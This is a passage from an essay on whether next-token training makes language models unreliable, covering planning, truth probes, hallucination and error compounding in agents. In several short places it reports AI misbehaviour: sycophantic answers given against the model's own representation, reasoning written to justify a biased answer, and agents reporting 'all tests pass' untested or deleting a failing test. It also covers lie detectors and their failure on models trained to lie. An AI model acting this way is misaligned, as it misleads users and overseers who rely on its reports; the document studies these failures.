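Having a function is also different from performing it well. A cracked thermometer still has the function of measuring temperature. WD-40 lubricates well although that isn't its function, and someone with a squeaking hinge can use it without knowing what it was designed for. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give a good reason to reject the word "just" in "just a next-token predictor". But even if post-training had never changed the function of language models, people could have found them reliable at some tasks by trying them, as they did with WD-40.

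What a system does depends on its surroundings as well as its training. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected an older OpenAI model, also named Codex, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information without changing what the model had been trained to predict. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of questions about genes, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

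### Planning a rhyme

The training objective does not determine how a model produces its outputs, so researchers have to examine the model's internals. It is natural to infer that a model trained to predict one token at a time does not plan beyond the next one. Rhyming verse is a good test of this. A model could begin the second line of a couplet and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end, or it could choose the rhyming word early and build the line towards it.

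Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or the sound of a rhyme. They traced which features strengthened which others on the way to an output. Because the substitute is an approximation, they also suppressed or amplified the same features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the tracing implied.

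The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

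The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model improvised the others or their tools missed the plan. Across all the prompts they tried, the method gave satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and they describe the cases they published as existence proofs. One such case is enough to refute the claim that next-token training can't produce planning, but it doesn't show how often models plan.

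Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. They gave five openly available Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The best continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to represent the noun before it chooses the article. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar words made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many mistakes.

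The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but the words leading up to the rhyme did little to prepare for it, and planning several tokens ahead was rare. Some of the smaller models also failed to use what they had worked out. They could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. This usually changed the rhyme several words later, and often the words in between. One model had completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes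 in "-ight", it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether a line leads up to its rhyme, they removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. These results suggest that small models plan more than Hanna and Ameisen found, but the two teams used different tests, so how much small models prepare for a rhyme remains unsettled. Both teams found that planning increases with model size.

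Maar and colleagues also found more planning in models tuned to follow instructions than in the corresponding base models, which suggests that post-training changes how a model works as well as how it sounds. But base models planned too, so next-token training alone can produce the ability. Hanna and Ameisen offer an explanation, which they haven't tested, for why it might produce the ability only weakly. During pretraining the model always continues real text, so if it would have written "a" before "accountant", it never has to continue from that mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, it does have to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

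In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the original result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Claude, inserting a rhyming word had a large effect at only one position. In the main example, the probability that Gemma would produce the word was 46% when it was inserted at that position and about 5 in 100 million when it was inserted anywhere else. But that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and the same intervention at the line break did nothing. So these models were hardly planning ahead in the sense that Claude was. Jacopin also reports that once an answer was fixed in the early layers, no later layer reversed it, even when it was wrong.

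That last result matters for reliability because a plan can lead to a false statement as easily as to a true one. When a prompt biases models towards a wrong answer, they often write reasoning to justify it, which Maar and colleagues count as a sign of planning. Planning also makes outputs more coherent, which makes errors harder to notice. For example, an agent that had settled on "all tests pass" before running the tests might write a well-organised report leading up to that claim.

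### Keeping count of a line

A second Anthropic study concerns predicting line breaks, a skill with a right answer. Many texts in training collections, such as source code, e-mails and court rulings, start a new line whenever the next word would make the current one exceed a fixed width. To predict the break, a model needs the current line's length in characters, the line width, and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, only token numbers with no lengths attached.

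Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

Inside the model, researchers found a running count of the characters in the current line. The count corresponds to a position along a curve, and ten features mark overlapping stretches of that curve. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one token to another, compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Later features combine that estimate with the length of the word the model is about to produce. If the word won't fit, a line break becomes the most probable next token.

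The researchers confirmed this by altering the model's representation of the number of characters in the current line. In one text, that number was 42. When they replaced the representation of 42 with that of another number, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Deleting the representation made the model's predictions seriously worse only where the next token was a line break.

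Here next-token training produced a model whose output depends on a fact, the length of the line, although nobody trained it to count. Its count is approximate. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the count from the network's early layers, the classifiers were typically off by about five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues also made the mechanism fail by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks a point where a new count might begin. Some of the counting heads attended to the inserted symbol, and the model no longer predicted the line break, to which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 two-character insertions the researchers tried, most did only moderate harm, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code or to punctuation that separates items.

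One interpretation the researchers offer is that the model misapplied something it had learned from code listings. A defender of the training argument can fairly cite this as an error that comes from the training text. But the researchers discovered it by looking at what else the counting heads did, not by deducing it from the objective. A developer who knew only that the model predicts tokens would have had no reason to try "@@".

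### Origins as evidence

A defender of the training argument can concede that the objective doesn't settle everything and still hold that it lets people predict a good deal. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for this. It starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The procedures inside a language model are obscure, but people know exactly what problem next-token training sets, because they wrote the objective. Researchers can reason from that objective to the model's behavior, as biologists reason from aerodynamics to the shape of a wing.

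Some of these researchers predicted from an analysis of next-token prediction that models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. Experiments on GPT-4 and other models confirmed this. The result counts against the complaint that explanations from training are uninformative, because the analysis produced a prediction that could have turned out false.

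The prediction is about differences in accuracy between kinds of task. It doesn't imply that any particular answer is wrong, or that outputs in general fail to depend on the facts. Ku and colleagues treat the procedure a system uses as a separate question that needs further experiments. Similarly, all birds obey the same laws of aerodynamics, but some soar and others flap. Ku and colleagues' case supports a weaker version of premise 2, on which people can use the training objective to decide where to look for errors. A developer who accepts this version has a reason to check some outputs more carefully than others.

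How much a system's origins should count depends on what else a person knows about it. Suppose one developer is so suspicious of next-token training that she starts out as if she had already watched the agent fail at eight repairs out of ten. A more optimistic colleague starts out as if he had watched it succeed at eight out of ten. Their estimates of its success rate are 20% and 80%. They then watch it attempt 200 repairs, of which 190 succeed. Adding these to what each began with gives

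$$\frac{2+190}{10+200}\approx 91\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8+190}{10+200}\approx 94\%$$

The difference between them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 3, and their views about training hardly matter any more for repairs of this kind. But if the next job is in a programming language they have never seen the agent use, the 200 repairs are a much poorer guide, and they have more reason to ask how much of that language the training text contained.

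## When learning to predict text means learning what is true

Premise 3 of the training argument is that training for likely text is not training for truth or success. This correctly describes what the loss measures, but it leaves open how often likely text is also true. A model predicts text on some subjects better if it keeps track of what is true, but on others it will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

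### What the best possible predictor does

Suppose the training text contains many sentences that name the capital of Australia. Canberra, the right answer, appears in 90% of them and Sydney in the other 10%. Let p(x) be the share of sentences that name x, and q(x) the probability the model gives to x. The model's expected loss on these sentences has two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

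The two sides are equal because the log p(x) terms on the right cancel. The entropy measures how varied the text is, and training can't change it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. It is never negative, and is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) for every x. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces how often each continuation appears in the text in a given context.

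A model that gives Canberra a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.33, which equals the entropy. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 99% it is 0.47. At 100% the loss would be infinite, because Sydney appears in some of the sentences. So next-token training discourages a model from giving the true answer a higher probability than its frequency in the training text.

The text a model generates can still be more accurate than the text it learned from. Greedy selection, which always picks the most probable next token, would produce Canberra every time, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would produce it 99% of the time. But if 60% of the sentences had named Sydney, greedy selection would always be wrong.

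The ideal prediction also depends on who seems to be writing. Suppose half the sentences come from careful authors, who are right 99% of the time, and half from careless authors, who are right 81% of the time. Authors are still right 90% of the time overall, but the ideal prediction is 99% when the text is clearly by a careful author and 81% when it is clearly by a careless one. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of author lowers its average loss from 0.33 to 0.27.

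Sometimes a text's style shows whether its author is careful. When it doesn't, the best clue may be whether the author has been right so far. Suppose authors are equally careful about all countries. If a text has already named the wrong capital for another country, there is a 95% probability that its author is careless, and the ideal prediction for Canberra falls to 82%. To adjust this way, a model has to detect that the earlier sentence was wrong. So next-token training can reward a model for distinguishing truth from falsehood, but it also rewards following one falsehood with another.

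### When likely text is true text

Likely text about a subject is true only if most people who write about it are right. Gomes and Shyam (2024) give a general reason to expect that they are in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. People have written down the results of centuries of observation and experiment, so the texts are "tightly tethered to the world". Popular misconceptions are an exception.

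The context also has to be one in which people write what they believe, unlike a novel or a joke, and the facts must not have changed since they wrote. An old railway timetable may have been accurate when it was printed but list trains that no longer run. The model must have learned the distribution well, either from many examples or from a pattern that covers new cases. Finally, the program that picks the tokens has to pick probable ones.

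An agent's report on the delivery bug meets these conditions better than most answers from memory. Programmers usually report test results correctly, and many texts contain such reports. The line "12 passed" is in the model's input, so the result doesn't have to come from memory.

### Truth as a means of prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply to Bender and colleagues and to Shanahan's first article. They argue that even if a model only predicts tokens, telling truth from falsehood may help it predict them. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but can still have beliefs about companies, because such beliefs help her make money.

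Levinstein and Herrmann accept that accurate beliefs may not always help. They cite models of evolution in which organisms do better by misperceiving their situation, and others in which learning about the environment brings no net benefit. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way next-token training could produce a representation of truth. They constructed artificial four-token texts, each with a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France Paris Churchill British". In 99% of the texts both attributes were right, and in the rest both were random.

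A small network, trained on text that nobody had labelled as true or false, memorised the right attributes within about 1,000 batches. At first it predicted the right second attribute even when the first was wrong. After about 7,500 batches, its internal activity began to separate true first attributes from false ones, and it gave the right second attribute a lower probability when the first was false.

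Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, is also less likely to give the right answer after reading false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete statements about the languages people speak. After two false statements, the probability of the right answer was less than a quarter of what it was after two true ones. When they shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, that probability tended to rise.

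The theory assumes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The direct evidence for this is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. But an accurate article can mention an event that didn't happen, such as a merger that fell through, so this result doesn't show that false statements cluster.

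In the artificial texts, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows the subject. If most authors wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would treat that as true.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers test for a representation of truth with a probe, a small classifier trained to sort true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. The probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly, although trained only on other subjects. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised that accuracy to only 53% to 60%.

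They also argue that better data might not solve the problem, because researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they know, and most such statements are also widely believed, easy to verify, or found in textbooks. A probe that detects one of these properties will seem to detect truth until it is tested on a true statement without that property or a false statement with it. Another method uses no labels and looks for a property that a statement and its negation never share. In their tests, this method mostly detected whether a statement contained a negation, and its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was between 50% and 57%.

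Even an accurate probe shows only that the model contains the information, not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe them.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why some probes work on new subjects and others fail. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic answers, where the model dropped its first answer to a science question in favor of the one preferred by a user who claimed expertise. They scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

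A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model contains both general and subject-specific representations of truth. When they shifted the model's activity along a subject-specific direction, the model became more confident in right answers. Shifting the activity along the general direction made the answers slightly worse, so the general representation may not contribute to truthful answers.

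Post-training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the post-trained version.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and every detector based on internal activity or token probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify what the models believed.

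These results count against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. But a model can produce output that conflicts with what it represents. Ying and colleagues think post-trained models represent when they are being sycophantic but still give the user's preferred answer. Developers also cannot yet rely on a probe to check an agent's report.

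### Errors that true training text would not prevent

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper shows that a base model would make such errors even if every statement in its training text were true.

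A model that always produces "I don't know" makes no such errors, and neither does one that only recites its training text. But these models don't match the distribution of the text well. To show what happens when a model does match it well, Kalai and colleagues reduce the problem of generating valid text to the simpler problem of recognising it.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to say which items are valid. Any language model can take this test, if a text counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err<sub>test</sub> be the share of test items the model misclassifies, and err the probability that it generates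 an error. Then

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification separately:

- **The model classifies an error as valid.** It must then give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to the misclassification rate.
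- **The model classifies a valid text as an error.** Valid texts make up only half the test, so the texts it misses have twice as large a share in the training text. A well-fitted model gives texts below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in the training text. Valid texts below the threshold can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must go to errors.

The bound matters when its last two terms are small. One of them, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%.

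The term δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their share of the training text. Next-token training tends to make δ small, because if that total were too high or too low, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" can avoid errors because its δ is large. If a model misclassifies 10% of the items in a test on birthdays and δ is 1%, at least 18.5% of the birthday statements it generates will be wrong.

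### Facts that appear only once

How many test items a model misclassifies depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove a second result for arbitrary facts of this kind. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once. With a probability of at least 99%, under the paper's assumptions,

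$$\text{err}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. If N is 100 million, s is 20% and δ is zero, the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time.

Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how many facts are missing from it, though a model may well have memorised the ones it saw once. The estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, also applies to birdwatching. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. Similarly, suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text are of birthdays that appear only once. If people ask about birthdays as often as the text mentions them, about a fifth of their questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. If authors usually give a date, a well-fitted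 model will give one for these birthdays too.

The bound doesn't apply to the capitals of countries, which appear in the text many times, and models rarely get them wrong. It also doesn't explain every hallucination. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models often invent references to books and articles, although most real titles appear in several places. They suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

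Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to a task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counts the letters reliably.

In programming, the name of a setting in an obscure library is arbitrary, so an agent working from memory might invent one. But the choice between `>` and `>=` follows from the delivery rule, so this result gives no reason to expect an error there.

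Kalai and colleagues stress that their analysis covers any method of fitting a model to a distribution of texts, whatever order the model produces the words in, and not just autocomplete. They say that, statistically, producing one word at a time is no more significant in a language model than in a human speaker.

The theorem therefore supports premise 3, since fitting likely text can lead to falsehoods even when all the training text is true. But it gives no reason to blame next-token prediction in particular. It also allows much lower error rates when a subject has learnable patterns or the training text often repeats its facts. Nor does the theorem make hallucination inevitable after post-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

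### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation of why hallucinations survive post-training. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right therefore has an expected score of c. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

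Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses k points. The expected score of an answer becomes c − k(1 − c), which is above zero only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). The table applies this to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice at 60% | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Answer | 0% |
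| 1 | 0.2 | Answer | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | Abstain | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | Abstain | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, scores a wrong repair the same as an admission of uncertainty. They propose that the main benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

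*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

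When GPT-5-mini was told that only right answers counted, it almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Much of the difference between the two models was therefore in how often they guessed. Instructions about scoring can change how often a model guesses, but the experiment didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks.

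### What each kind of training rewards

Next-token training, human ratings and checkable results each reward something different, and each can favour a falsehood.

| Training | What it rewards | If the model doesn't know a birthday | In the delivery bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | What an author would probably write | A date, if authors usually give one | The edit and report that usually follow such a bug |
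| Human ratings | What raters prefer | A confident date, if the raters don't check it | A clear and reassuring report |
| Checkable results | What passes the check | A guess, unless wrong answers cost points | An edit that passes the tests, even if the checkout page still charges |

Post-training can correct errors that come from the training text. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital will prefer that answer no matter how many authors write Sydney. But raters can also reward confidence. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but reinforcement learning made the match worse.

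Training on results that can be checked comes closest to rewarding truth or success, provided the check measures what the user wants. But what a model learns from this training may not carry over to facts that nobody checks. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite studies in which extended reasoning increased hallucinations and made models less likely to decline to answer. They think current training favours answering over admitting ignorance.

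They also cite an attempt to train models to confess their failures. The models learned to confess deliberate violations of safety rules, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues argue that this is because a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of having made.

A defender of the training argument can therefore find a reason for caution at every stage of training, but only the first of these reasons comes from next-token prediction. The later ones depend on the raters and checks that developers choose, and changing the penalty for a wrong answer can change which response scores best.

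### How often current models get facts wrong

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The error rates below follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with comparison | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
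| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The comparison reduced errors in all four models, by about two thirds in three of them. It also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model that answers most questions correctly but never abstains still scores 100%. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so about 37% of all its responses were wrong.

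Such tests concentrate on facts that models are likely to get wrong, so the figures don't measure how often a model errs in ordinary use. The figures still differ greatly between models that all began with next-token training.

Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, and little from models getting better at separating the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average without indicating which answers are wrong. For example, if a model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones.

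Yona and colleagues simulated a more realistic case, a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. The model tended to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but the confidence levels overlapped a lot. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. It would still have to withhold about 28% of them if its confidence signals were as good as the best they found in published studies of realistic factual questions.

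An agent with a search tool can look up a birthday instead of guessing. But it still has to recognise that it needs to search, and to decide what to do if the source disagrees with what it has learned. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that current search agents are poor at judging when to search and often do it unnecessarily.

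## What changes when outputs are actions

Premise 5 of the training argument is that an agent's actions, like its statements, are merely plausible. But people judge an action by whether it achieves the goal, even if it looks unusual.

The action also has to stay within limits, many of them unstated. An agent could stop the test for a $50 order from failing by deleting the test, or by making delivery free on every order, which would cost the shop money on other orders. A developer who asks for a fix rarely thinks to rule these out.

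Acting affects reliability in two opposite ways. One is that mistakes can build up and do harm. A false sentence does no harm until someone relies on it, but if an agent sets a price too high in a live online shop, the next customer is overcharged. Each action also changes the conditions for the next one, and some actions, such as sending an e-mail, can't be undone.

The other effect is that actions produce feedback. A chatbot that gives the wrong birthday has nothing in its input to show the mistake, but when an agent writes `==` instead of `>=`, a failed test can reveal it. The model's next tokens then depend on the test result, which comes from outside the model.

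Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between pragmatic actions, which advance a task, and epistemic actions, which improve the evidence for the next decision. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic, while turning the whole cube to see the far side is epistemic. An agent can gather missing evidence by opening a file, make evidence easier to use by sorting a list of orders by amount, or create new evidence by placing a trial order for exactly $50. If the checkout page has its own copy of the delivery rule, only the trial order exposes the fault, and more reasoning doesn't help an agent that has never looked at that page. Liu and colleagues argue that agents already have many of the tools they need, but that developers pay too little attention to whether an agent can tell when its evidence is inadequate.

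### The compounding argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models which generate text token by token are doomed on long outputs, because small errors multiply. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens are all right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a model gets all of 100 tokens correct about 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 tokens correct about once in 23,000 attempts. To get all of 10,000 tokens correct half the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 14,400.

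The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent and never corrected. It also counts an output as a failure if a single token is wrong.

The share of sessions without errors depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose an agent misreads the task in one session out of ten and gets 10 of that session's 100 tokens wrong, and makes no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per token, as in LeCun's example, but 90% of its sessions are free of errors, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent.

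Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, concentrate on the assumption that all tokens are alike. They divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which follow from grammar and the words nearby. In the agent's session, `>=` is a key token and most words of the closing message are not. With a separate error rate for each group, the probability that the whole output is right is roughly

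$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

An output of 1,000 tokens might have 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and 980 others with an error rate of 0.01%. All the key tokens would be correct 82% of the time and all the others 91% of the time, so the whole output would be correct about 74% of the time.

The probability in this example is higher than LeCun's because most tokens are easy, which lowers the average error rate to about 0.03%. The difference between the two groups isn't the cause, since 1,000 tokens that each had that error rate would also have a 74% chance of all being right.

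How quickly success falls on longer outputs depends on how fast the number of key tokens grows. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. At that rate, the example would have 90 key tokens instead of 20, and the probability of an entirely correct output would drop from 74% to 37%. They suggest that key tokens increase more slowly than length and may reach a maximum, since even a book rests on a limited number of decisions. But if an output of 10,000 tokens still had only 20 key tokens and the error rates stayed the same, it would be entirely correct only 30% of the time. To avoid that drop, the easy tokens would also have to become easier as the text went on, which Arbuzov and colleagues expect. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark, so their formula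 shows that rapid decay is avoidable in principle, but not how fast real outputs decay.

### Catching and repairing errors

For an agent, the step is usually a more useful unit than the token, because a step has a result that can reveal an error. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each has a 2% chance of going wrong. Without repair, the agent completes the task 36% of the time. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and it succeeds 90% of the time. In general, if c is the share of errors it repairs, the probability of success is

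$$\bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 2% |
| Half | 61% | 13% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 67% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 96% |

Repair slows the decline but doesn't stop it, so longer tasks require a higher repair rate or fewer errors. The calculation also assumes that repairs cause no new errors and that an error does no lasting damage before the agent finds it.

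Agents seem to have improved in this respect. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes agents' growing ability to do longer tasks mainly to their being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

A program can correct some of a model's errors without feedback from its actions, by having the model solve a problem several times and taking the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. This method works when different attempts go wrong in different ways. If the model lacks a fact, every attempt may fail in the same way, and then voting won't help.

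A theorem in Majumdar (2026), *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, seems to support LeCun. It measures how far an output is from a correct one and calls the output acceptable if the distance is within a set tolerance. Suppose that, at every step of an output that is still acceptable, the next token has at least a probability ε of making it unacceptable. For an output of L tokens, the theorem then gives

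$$P(\text{acceptable}) \le \gamma(L)\,e^{-\varepsilon L}$$

The factor γ(L) is at most 1 and accounts for errors that lead to further errors. If ε is 2% and the output is 50 tokens long, the probability that it is acceptable is at most 37%.

The proof assumes that extending an output never brings it closer to the correct one, so later tokens never undo an error. This is reasonable if the distance is the number of wrong tokens in a finished text. It doesn't fit the delivery fix, where the user cares about the final state of the file. If the agent writes `==`, sees a test fail and changes it to `>=`, its output still contains a wrong token, but the shop charges correctly. The assumption fits better when actions can't be undone. An agent that e-mails a thousand customers the wrong price can send a correction, but the customers will still have read the first message.

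Majumdar also proves that a perfect checker, which finds each deviation and corrects it before generation continues, reduces the further errors a mistake causes. Whether such a checker can exist depends on the task. In code, a program can often detect a missing bracket or a wrong data type close to where it occurs. In a poem, whether a word is right may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet.

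### When training fails to teach the plan

The compounding argument concerns errors that a model makes while generating. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish these from a failure to learn the right prediction. If a model has learned a good plan but sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out, a program that checks its steps and backtracks can still recover the plan, but it can't recover a plan the model never learned.

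Their example is a simple map in which several separate roads lead out from a central point, each passing through a series of stops. The model receives the centre, a destination at the end of one road and a list of the connections, and has to write out the stops from the centre to the destination. The easy method is to start at the destination, trace the road back to the centre and reverse the result.

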